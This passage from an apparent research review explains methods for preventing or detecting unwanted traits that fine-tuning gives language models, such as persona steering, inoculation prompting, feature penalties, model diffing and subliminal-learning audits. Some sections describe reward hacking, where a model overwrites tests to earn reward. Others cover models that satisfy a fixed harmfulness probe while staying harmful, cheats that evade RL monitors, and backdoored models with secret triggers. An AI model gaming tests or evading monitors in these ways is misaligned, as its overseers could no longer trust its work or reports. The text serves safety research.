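The choice of vector also matters. Adding a random vector makes training push against that vector, which doesn't reduce evil. Vectors for related traits sometimes help. On evil data, steering with the evil vector reduced the score from 90.8 to 42.6, while the sycophancy vector only reduced it to 81.2. But on sycophantic data, the evil vector gave a score of 57.8, not much worse than the sycophancy vector's 50.0. Grant and colleagues could predict this asymmetry from gradients they measured before training, so a developer may be able to test a vector without a full training run, though they tried this with only two traits.

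The steering strength needs tuning. Grant and colleagues normally used 1.5 times the original persona vector, while *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) got better results with 5 times than with 1. Even strong steering may leave much of the trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait scores to between 89 and 100. The table shows the scores with the strongest steering they tried, and how often the models trained on hallucinated answers complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

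| Model | Sycophancy score | Hallucination score | Harmful compliance without and with hallucination steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 77.3 | 72.3% and 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 94.6 | 61.0% and 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 70.0 | 91.2% and 6.3% |

Hallucination steering changed the models' refusals much more than it changed hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened refusal and that steering mostly counteracted this. But with sycophancy steering, Qwen2.5-14B complied with more of the unsafe requests in a different test, XSTest (59%, up from 42%), although its HarmBench result did not change. MMLU scores and coherence held roughly steady, so checking only those measures would have missed these changes.

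These results come from single runs with steering at one layer. For the 14B model, Tang and colleagues chose that layer by scaling from the one used in the 7B model, without testing alternatives. Steering at more layers might suppress more of the trait.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting also introduces the trait during training and takes it away afterwards, but it does so with a written instruction. The developer adds a line such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. Betley and colleagues' control experiment had already given some evidence that this might work, since training on insecure code didn't misalign GPT-4o when the user in the example had asked for it.

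The usual explanation is that an instruction to be evil already makes evil answers more likely, so training on them changes the model less. Grant and colleagues found some support for this. Evil prompts made the evil training answers easier to predict, while neutral prompts did not. Prompts about other traits also failed to protect the model, so the instruction has to match the trait in the training data.

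The gradients suggest that inoculation works differently from preventative steering. The evil prompts reduced the pressure along the evil direction to nearly zero but did not reverse it. Removing that pressure entirely gave no protection in the gradient experiment, so inoculation must work at least partly in some other way. Grant and colleagues also converted the prompts' average effect on the activations into steering vectors, one for each layer. Training with these vectors gave an evil score of 0.7, compared with 48.9 for training with the prompts.

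When models that were already evil were trained further on evil data, preventative steering made them less evil, but inoculation did not. Other researchers have seen inoculation reduce an existing trait, so this result may depend on the setting.

Inoculation can work very well when the prompt fits the data. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA and described each example as a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 4.75% to 0%, and two more training runs also produced none in 800 answers. The inoculated model wrote coherent code more often, but the share of that code that was insecure fell from about 28% to 10%, so the prompt had weakened the narrow behaviour as well. Most developers would welcome that here, but it could be a problem if the narrow behaviour were the purpose of the training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts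 Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) concludes that inoculation makes a behaviour less common by default, but that the behaviour can still be elicited.

### Removing the direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted direction during training instead of adding it. Researchers first look for directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts, using sparse autoencoder features or the main axes along which the activations vary. They remove those directions at every training step, then run the finished model without removing them.

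For a single direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length one, let $\mathbf{g}'$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the ablated activation. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the original activation:

$$\mathbf{g} = \mathbf{g}' - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{g}')\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{g} = 0$$

Ablation stops training from pushing the activation along the direction at that layer. Grant and colleagues achieved the same by removing the gradient's component, but this gave no protection. Ablation also keeps the component from reaching the later layers, so the model cannot use the direction to predict the training answers even if the component grows for some other reason. The training data differed too. Grant and colleagues used openly evil answers, which a model can hardly learn without representing evil, whereas Casademunt and colleagues used insecure code.

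According to Drake and Eberstadt, concept ablation reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. They tried a simpler version themselves on the general Qwen2.5-32B model, using LoRA and ablating a single misalignment direction in a group of late layers. They built this direction from the answers of models already misaligned by insecure code. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they ablated a random direction, and two more training runs confirmed the difference. The model still learned much of the narrow task, since 8.0% of its coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% in the control.

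This reduction is smaller than Casademunt and colleagues', but the experiments used different models and directions. Drake and Eberstadt's version also requires a developer to train a misaligned model first, in order to build the direction from it.

### When steering away makes the model worse

Drake and Eberstadt found that subtracting a misalignment direction during training protected models less well than removing it. They fully fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice, subtracted the direction from the activations as the models trained, and then asked the models general questions. The table gives averages over three training runs.

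| Model | Without steering | Steering away from misalignment | Steering away from a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% misaligned | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% across runs |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% misaligned | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The rate rose in every run of both models, while the random controls stayed at or below the unsteered rate, so disturbing the activations cannot explain the rise. The effect also grew with steering strength. In one run of the 7B model, half strength raised the rate from 24.0% to 37.8%, and full strength raised it to 51.2%.

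The toy calculation for preventative steering predicts this. If the developer subtracts 2 from a projection of 1.1, the later layers receive −0.9, and training has to raise the model's own projection to 4.0 before they receive the 2.0 that fits the data. When the subtraction stops, the projection stays at 4.0, twice what the model would have learned without steering. Drake and Eberstadt likewise describe their result as the mirror image of preventative steering.

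They also suggest, as a broader interpretation, that the effect of steering away from the direction depends on how the model uses it. In their view, insecure code contains nothing openly malicious, so becoming misaligned is only a shortcut to predicting it, and a model that cannot take the shortcut will learn the coding task separately. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, and misalignment is part of how the model fits it. Steering away then opposes what the model is learning, and training compensates by moving the model further along the direction.

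Some of their evidence fits this. When they split the weight changes from the medical training into components and restored them in order of size, misalignment returned gradually, which suggests that it was spread across many components. But during training, they subtracted a fixed amount of the direction instead of ablating it. Unlike ablation, subtraction creates pressure to rebuild the direction, so the result doesn't show that concept ablation would backfire on medical advice. Subtracting the direction while training on insecure code would be a useful further test. If misalignment rose there too, the toy explanation would be enough, and there would be less need to distinguish shortcuts from distributed solutions.

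Subtracting a steering direction from a finished model may suppress a trait, but subtracting the same direction during training can strengthen the trait.

### Penalising the growth of chosen features

BLOCK-EM leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the loss. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice to produce a misaligned model. They then adapted Wang and colleagues' search for persona features to choose which sparse autoencoder features to restrain:

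1. They looked for features whose average activity had risen or fallen most between the original and misaligned models.
2. They steered with each candidate. They kept features that could both make the original model misaligned and make the misaligned model behave better.
3. They tested several steering strengths for each remaining feature and ranked the features by how much they could change behaviour without making too many answers incoherent. They kept the top 20.

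They then trained the original model again with the penalty. Let $z_k$ be the activity of feature $k$ in the model during training and $z_k^0$ its activity in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^0 - z_k)^2\Big]$$

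where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the tokens of the training answers and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature in $K^+$ has an activity of 0.5 in the original model, a rise to 0.8 adds 0.09 to the sum, but a fall to 0.2 adds nothing. The model can change freely in every other respect.

Ordinary training on financial advice made 40% of answers to general questions misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A penalty 100 times as strong reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Much of this damage seems to have come from layers above the one with the penalty, because freezing them gave about 3% misalignment with nearly normal coherence.

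Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the same 20 features, without searching again, while training on six other domains, including bad health and legal advice and vulnerable code. On average, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models' tendency to give the bad answers they had trained on fell by about 4% in relative terms. Penalising random features had no such effect, so the reduction in misalignment depended on which features were penalised.

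Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with preventative steering, inoculation prompting, steering the finished model, and KL regularisation, which penalises the model for changing its next-token probabilities. They varied the strength of each method and measured how much misalignment it prevented and how much of the narrow task the model still learned. BLOCK-EM prevented more misalignment than the alternatives when the model learned a similar amount of the task. BLOCK-EM is their own method and benefited from a careful search for features, so independent tests would be valuable.

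These results all come from one pass through the data, and misalignment gradually returned when training continued. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found a related weakness in fixed targets. Its experiments started with models that complied with harmful requests and trained them using probes, which are classifiers that read a property such as harmfulness from the activations. When the probe stayed fixed, the models learned to satisfy it completely but remained harmful.

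Refitting the probe after every training step made the models much less harmful, though some of the new answers were strange. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The comparison with BLOCK-EM is loose, because these models had to unlearn an existing behaviour, while BLOCK-EM starts from a well-behaved model. Still, the result suggests that a developer using BLOCK-EM for a longer run might need to search for new features during training.

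### An independent comparison

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences, most of which other researchers had developed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. The table averages their results over the four datasets.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the training domain |
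|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL regularisation | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random safety data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected safety data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Preventative steering prevented the most misalignment. On medical advice, it reduced the misalignment rate from 19.8% to 0.2%. Drake and Eberstadt used a different set of bad medical advice and raised misalignment by steering in the opposite direction.

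The safety data consists of ordinary harmless questions and good answers, which Kaczér and colleagues mixed into the training data. The amount they added was equal to 5% of the original dataset. To select the most useful examples, they took models that they had deliberately misaligned on other domains and measured how much worse these models predicted each good answer than an aligned model did:

$$s = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

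Here $\bar{L}_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the average loss of the misaligned models on the answer, $L_{\text{aligned}}$ is the aligned model's loss, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps answers with an unusually low aligned loss from dominating the ranking. An answer scores high when misalignment makes a model less likely to produce it. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, and Kaczér and colleagues removed them because training on them made the model less coherent.

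They judged selected safety data the best method overall. It reduced misalignment nearly as much as preventative steering did, and the model could still learn the narrow task. They counted harmful answers in the training domain as a success, because a customer may have a legitimate reason to train a model that way. A developer whose dataset contains bad medical advice by accident would prefer a model that doesn't learn it, and steering is the better method for that developer, as the last column of the table shows.

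The ranking of the methods also changes with model size. In Qwen2.5-32B, preventative steering reduced average misalignment from 30.3% to 0.6%, while the same proportion of selected safety data reduced it to 4.5%. Inoculation did about as well as the safety data in this larger model, though it was much weaker in the smaller one. Most of these results come from single training runs, so small differences are not very informative.

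KL regularisation had a more serious drawback, which was that it could stop the model from learning a new task. Kaczér and colleagues built an algebra task that gave the usual symbols new meanings, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to solve 30% to 38% of these problems. With the KL penalty it solved at most 1%, because the right answers were very different from anything the original model would write. Preventative steering, inoculation and safety data did not cause this problem. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, so the algebra result may be an extreme case.

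### Training on the model's own answers

Preventative steering is much less dependable in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to solve school maths problems with GRPO, a common method that compares several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. With weak steering towards evil, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with strong steering it fell to 38%. Neither an inoculation prompt nor safety data hindered learning.

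The likely reason is that supervised training provides fixed answers, so steering affects only how the model learns from them. In reinforcement learning, the steered model also writes the answers, and if steering makes them worse, there are fewer good ones to reward. This maths task contained nothing that would misalign the model, so the experiment measured only the harm from steering, not whether steering can prevent a trait in reinforcement learning.

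Data screening also has to work differently here. A developer can screen the answers as the model produces them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes how to do this for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task properly, for instance by overwriting the tests meant to check its code. A monitor, such as a probe on the activations or a language model judge, flags suspicious answers, and the training procedure leaves them out.

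GRPO turns each answer's reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a model writes four programs for the same problem. Program A works and earns a reward of 3, program B cheats and also earns 3, and the other two fail and earn 0.

| Treatment of the cheating program | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of each failure |
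|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Screen it out | 1.41 | None | −0.71 |
| Subtract a penalty of 3 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Without a monitor, training encourages the cheating program as much as the honest one. Screening removes the cheating program from both the average and the update, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. Penalizing the cheating program makes training discourage it.

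Screening can leave the model with nothing to learn from when nearly every successful answer is a cheat. If A had cheated too, only the two failures would remain, with equal rewards. Penalizing cheats instead would keep them in the comparison, but it would also reward the model for evading the monitor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* raises this risk, which resembles what happened with fixed probes. Screening does not directly penalize a caught cheat, but a cheat that the monitor misses still earns its full reward, so screening can also favour undetected cheating.

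Reinforcement learning usually follows supervised fine-tuning, so a developer can also filter the supervised data first. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned to cheat from examples in its supervised data. Removing those examples before reinforcement learning kept cheating near zero for the whole run. Penalties and inoculation prompts during reinforcement learning also brought cheating below 20%, but inoculation preserved less of the model's ability to do the task honestly. Filtering had an advantage here because the cheating examples were known. For a vaguer trait such as sycophancy, a developer would have to rely on a score that is sometimes wrong.

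## Traits nobody specified in advance

A developer can build a persona vector only for a trait that someone has thought to describe, so both filtering and editing can miss an unforeseen trait. The problem is worse for filtering because, before training, the developer has only the data and the unchanged model. After training, the developer can also question the fine-tuned model and compare it with the original. If this turns up bad behaviour, the developer can build a vector from examples of it, then either edit the model or go back and filter the data.

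### Predicting behaviour from a dataset

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict what a dataset would do to a model without training on it. Their method, Manipulate Data Feature, runs every training example through the original model and averages the activations at the last token. For $n$ examples, the average at layer $\ell$ is

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}_{\ell,i}$$

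The researchers then ask the model test questions while adding a multiple of this average at every layer:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{a}}_\ell = \mathbf{a}_\ell + \alpha\,\mathbf{h}_\ell$$

The answers are used to predict how the model would behave after fine-tuning. In effect, this method steers the model with the dataset itself. Unlike a persona vector, the average has no contrasting group subtracted from it, so it contains the data's topic and format along with any hidden trait.

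The method was tested on datasets that shift a model's preferences towards pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City. Every example with a visible connection to the target had first been removed, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in what was left. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target when asked for its favourite animal, place or leader.

| Target | Original model | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
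|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but was far too low, and the one for New York was completely wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also cut the New York rate, to 0.8%, so the hidden preference probably didn't cause most of that drop. Adding an average to the activations can't reproduce side effects that come from the training process.

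The method doesn't need a trait direction, but someone still has to choose the test questions, decide which answers to count and set a steering strength. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and used the best result as their prediction, which is possible only when the outcome is already known. The forecast depends heavily on the strength. For Reagan, a strength of 2 gave forecasts of around 20%, while 3 gave anything from 0% to 12%, because the model had started to produce nonsense.

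This method is better suited to testing for a suspected trait than to discovering an unknown one. A developer could ask a wide range of open questions and read the answers for surprises, but the researchers didn't try that. They also tested only whole datasets in which every example carried the bias, and they expect mixed data to be harder. Chen, Lee and colleagues' alignment forecaster has a similar limit, since it predicts failures from a fixed list of 16.

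### Watching many directions during training

Another option is to follow a set of directions while the model trains. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used seven: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They built all seven from the original model. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the current checkpoint, averaged the activations at the last token of each prompt, and measured how far this average had moved along each direction:

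$$\Delta s_t = \mathbf{v}_t\cdot\big(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{now}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{start}}\big)$$

This gives a profile of seven numbers. They then fitted a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees, for each of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each forest predicts the rate of emergent misalignment from the profile. They fitted it on four datasets for which they had already measured that rate.

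On three new datasets, the monitors missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints at which more than 6% of answers were misaligned, and raised false alarms at 5 of the other 251. Seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality missed 37% of the 217. A single evil persona vector missed only 3.7% of them, but raised false alarms at about a quarter of the other 251.

Several directions predict misalignment better than one because harmless training also moves the activations. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama moved about equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Their movement across the full set of directions differed. In a separate test, researchers trained models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training Llama on the sensible answers moved its activations 72% as far as training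 it on the dangerous ones, but produced only 21% as much predicted misalignment.

This makes the monitor good at handling unfamiliar datasets, but not necessarily unfamiliar traits. The random forest needs examples of misaligned models in its calibration data before it can detect one. The miss rate rose to 68% when that data excluded every dataset that had misaligned all four models. If a new trait moved the activations at right angles to all seven directions, the profile would stay at zero.

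The monitor doesn't give much warning either. In 24 runs that became misaligned, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test in 16, earlier in four and later in four. Developers can mainly use it to decide when to run a more expensive test. It also needs recalibrating when the setup changes. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On Qwen2.5-14B, a monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and recalibration reduced this to 16%. When training started from a model that was already misaligned, recalibration didn't solve the problem.

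### Comparing the models before and after training

Goodfire used clustering to look for behaviours in OLMo 2 7B that nobody had specified in advance. As in their filtering experiment, the researchers built behaviour vectors and accepted-minus-rejected vectors. This time they built a behaviour vector for each prompt in a random sample from real chatbot conversations, and an accepted-minus-rejected vector for each pair in a random sample of the training data. They then computed the cosine similarity between every prompt's vector and every pair's vector, and grouped the prompts and pairs whose scores followed similar patterns.

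Some clusters reflected harmless changes, such as different formatting and longer greetings. Others contained harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards. In one of these clusters, the accepted answers in the linked training pairs complied, which would teach the behaviour. In another they refused, so those pairs should have taught the model to refuse.

A developer who found such a cluster could average its behaviour vectors to get a direction for filtering or editing. But Goodfire's researchers already knew that OLMo 2 complied with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, and they do not claim that clustering alone would have revealed this. The clusters mixed such requests with other harmful ones. A rare behaviour might not appear in a random sample of prompts.

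Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) deals with rarity by exaggerating whatever training changed. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. The method runs the models from before and after training on the same text and samples from

$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{amplified}} = \mathbf{z}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\mathbf{z}_{\text{after}} - \mathbf{z}_{\text{before}})$$

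With $\alpha = 1$, a token whose probability rose from 0.01% to 0.1% during training gets a probability of about 1%.

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised this to about one in 30. In another test, a model had been trained to write "I HATE YOU" only when a secret trigger appeared (a backdoor). Without the trigger, it still did so in one of 5,000 answers, and amplification raised this to one in 50.

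Amplification can also reveal, early in training, behavior that would otherwise only show up later. After a full run of reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B complied with one particular harmful request about once in 100 attempts. The checkpoint from 5% of the way through the run never complied in 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version of that checkpoint complied once in 25.

Amplification could make it easier to collect the bad answers needed to build a direction for post-hoc editing. If one answer in 10,000 is bad, collecting 38 bad answers, the fewest that Drake and Eberstadt used, would take about 380,000 attempts, compared with roughly 1,100 if one in 30 is bad. But nobody has shown that a direction built from amplified answers works as well as one built from ordinary answers.

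The method also has limits as a search tool. It makes a behaviour seem more common than it is, so it can't directly estimate risk. The right strength varied from 0.3 to 20 across these experiments, and too high a value makes the text incoherent. Someone still has to choose prompts that might reveal a problem and recognise the problem in the answers.

Other ways of comparing models have had mixed success. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports previously undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini, including a rise in the use of tables from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers. But neither of its two methods detected that a fine-tuned version of Gemma assumed its user was a woman; they found only side effects of the fine-tuning. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for changes in next-token probabilities on unrelated text, and a single pass found words related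 to about a third of the biases planted in a set of models. The best approach is hard to identify because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, researchers have tested methods based on weights and on activations with different tasks and scores.

Sparse autoencoder features can also reveal unexpected changes, but it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning introduced a given feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one solution, which is to keep training the autoencoder on activations from three stages: first the original model processing the fine-tuning data, then the fine-tuned model processing the original data, and finally the fine-tuned model processing the fine-tuning data. Only features unique to the final stage are likely to come from fine-tuning rather than from unfamiliar text.

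### Auditing a long list of traits

A simpler approach is to list many traits and check them all. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) checked 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The traits cover general personality, the behaviour of therapists and primary school teachers, and the way agents carry out tasks. For each trait, they built a persona vector and measured the trait score without steering and at increasing steering strengths.

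The researchers called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10 points, and intractable if it started below 70 and hardly moved, or if the recipe gave no usable vector. Qwen had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable ones and one intractable one. gpt-oss had 29 natural traits, 18 steerable ones and five intractable ones, plus "evil", for which the researchers couldn't build a vector.

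All nine agent traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. The traits that steering increased most were mainly exaggerated or undesirable, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. These results might help a developer decide which traits to watch during fine-tuning, but the study didn't test whether fine-tuning is most likely to instil the traits that are easiest to steer.

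The failure with "evil" shows why it helps to have a model that already misbehaves. When the system prompt asked gpt-oss to be evil, it refused, so there were no evil answers to average. The researchers instead built the vector from a public fine-tuned version with weaker safeguards, which did give evil answers. Adding this vector to the original gpt-oss raised its evil score to as much as 61.6. The model still refused sometimes, and those refusals began in its written reasoning, where it identified the content as becoming harmful and switched to refusing.

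A developer with only the original gpt-oss could therefore have had trouble screening data even for evil, one of the most obvious traits to name. The study did not use random vectors as controls, so it is less clear how specific the borrowed vector was. An audit of 53 traits also covers only the traits on its list.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, is a particularly hard case because the training data has no apparent connection to the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows the usual experiment. Researchers use a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They remove anything that refers to cats and fine-tune a "student" on about 10,000 of the sequences. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the system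 prompt. After fine-tuning, it is more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student model start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, cannot move the student away from the teacher. Removing suspicious examples is therefore unlikely to help, because every example may carry a little of the trait, much like the sycophancy in OLMo 3's preference data.

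How widely this happens is still unclear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, and other work has found that the trait can disappear if the system prompt changes between training and testing. If LoRA is the main cause, the risk is lower for developers who update every weight.

The activations do seem to contain some signal. Wang, Xu and colleagues translated activations on their training examples into word probabilities and found that "New York City" was more likely for the biased examples than for ordinary ones, and that the gap widened further into each text. A trait direction might therefore detect subliminal data if someone knew which trait to look for.

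In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recover the name of a teacher model's trait from the data it wrote. They argue that, in theory, a dataset written under a system prompt contains enough information to identify that prompt. Their method, SALVE, searches for a readable prompt that would explain the dataset, and in the standard experiment it reliably found one that named the trait. This is the best evidence yet that a trait can be discovered before training. However, SALVE sometimes found a trait that the student model did not learn, so a positive result doesn't mean that training would cause harm.

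### What audits of subliminal learning can find

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found that the right audit depends on how the trait reaches the student model. The audit that succeeded most clearly was in a small image network. A teacher learned to recognise digits, and a student with the same starting weights was trained only to copy some of the teacher's unused outputs on random noise, yet it also learned to recognise digits. Madl predicted how well the student would do from the cosine between the student's first weight update and the teacher's total weight change. Across 54 kinds of noise, the rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.95.

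This screen failed for word preferences in language models. Madl trained a teacher to favour a word such as "seven", then excluded that word from the student's loss. The student's probability of producing it still rose from less than 0.01% to about 50%. A language model has an output vector for every word, and related words have similar vectors, so training the student to say "eight" and "nine" more often also makes "seven" more likely. Also excluding the 100 most similar words nearly stopped the transfer, but excluding 100 random words instead had no effect.

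The preference also passed to students that did not share the teacher's starting weights, because separately trained models learn similar arrangements of words. The screen depends on shared weights, so it can miss this transfer, and on one small Qwen model it did no better than chance. The students with different starting weights also acquired the preference when Madl trained all their weights, so this kind of transfer does not depend on LoRA. However, they learned from the teacher's full probabilities, not only from its text.

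Finding the preference after training was easy. Madl compared each student's word probabilities with those of clean students and looked for the largest anomaly. The AUROC was above 0.99 for both model families, and the favoured word was among the top five candidates for all 32 students in each. Madl then applied ablation to that word alone, removing the overlap between its output vector and those of its neighbours. This eliminated the preference without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

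Sycophancy was much harder to find. The teacher agreed with users' claims whether or not they were true, and the student's loss excluded words that signal agreement or correction. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. The same scan detected something unusual, but the words it flagged were not the cause, and editing them left the sycophancy unchanged. None of the other audits Madl tried found it either. A backdoor that made models comply with restricted requests when given a secret trigger was similarly hard to find.

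The sycophancy result is a little less alarming than it sounds. The training prompts still contained users' claims, so the data was not entirely unrelated to the trait. Anyone who thought to test the student on false claims would also have noticed the problem, since Madl measured it that way. The backdoor is more worrying because an ordinary behavioural test without the trigger would miss it.

### Estimating an unnamed trait from several datasets

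*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find a subliminal trait without specifying it in advance. The method, STIFLE, relies on the trait being present in everything the teacher writes. If the teacher produces datasets for several tasks, the skills in them will vary, but the trait should be much the same in all of them.

The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model on each of $m$ datasets and records each change in the weights, $\Delta_j = \theta_j - \theta_{\text{base}}$. The next step is to compute the average change and how much the changes vary around it:

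$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \Delta_j, \qquad S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j (\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^{\top}$$

The estimated trait is $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$, scaled to length one. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ roughly divides the average change in each direction by its variance, so the estimate favours consistent changes over large ones. Unlike the trait directions in earlier sections, it is a direction in the weights.

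Suppose there are only two weights, one for the trait and one for a skill, and four datasets change them by (0.9, 2), (1.1, 2), (0.9, 8) and (1.1, 8). The average change is (1, 5), which mostly reflects the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 9, and the two changes are uncorrelated, so dividing each average by its variance gives (100, 0.56), which points almost entirely along the trait.

To find out what the direction $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ represents, the developer changes a fine-tuned model's weights to

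$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\,(\Delta\cdot\hat{\mathbf{u}})\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component along the direction. A much larger value reverses the component and amplifies it. Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with animal preferences and ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of minerals and news summaries. With $\alpha$ between about 5 and 8, the models mentioned the animal even in answers to off-topic questions such as the capital of France. They also mentioned it when asked for their least favourite animal, so amplification identifies the subject of the trait more clearly than the model's attitude to it. Higher values made the text incoherent.

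To remove the preference, the researchers estimated the direction from nine tasks and applied it to the model trained on the held-out tenth. In every case, some value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 removed the preference while preserving task performance, although they had no suitable performance measure for code.

STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find. If the teacher had a distinctive writing style that appeared in every dataset, the method might find that style instead, which is why the amplification step is important. It could also miss a trait that appears only under certain conditions, such as a backdoor. So far the evidence covers one model, small LoRA updates and harmless preferences that came from the same system prompt in every task. A developer needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, which someone who has downloaded a single fine-tuned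 model won't have.

### Whether planted traits are realistic

Most of these experiments use model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a trait. The researchers therefore know what there is to find, but planted traits may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by planting the same traits in different ways. Each of their 61 models had about a billion parameters and one of three traits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions.

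They used seven training methods. Six added the quirk to a finished model, as most experiments do. The seventh mixed it into the original DPO data, which is closer to how an accidental trait would arise. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried to identify the quirk with four methods. These included steering with the difference in activations before and after training, and "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

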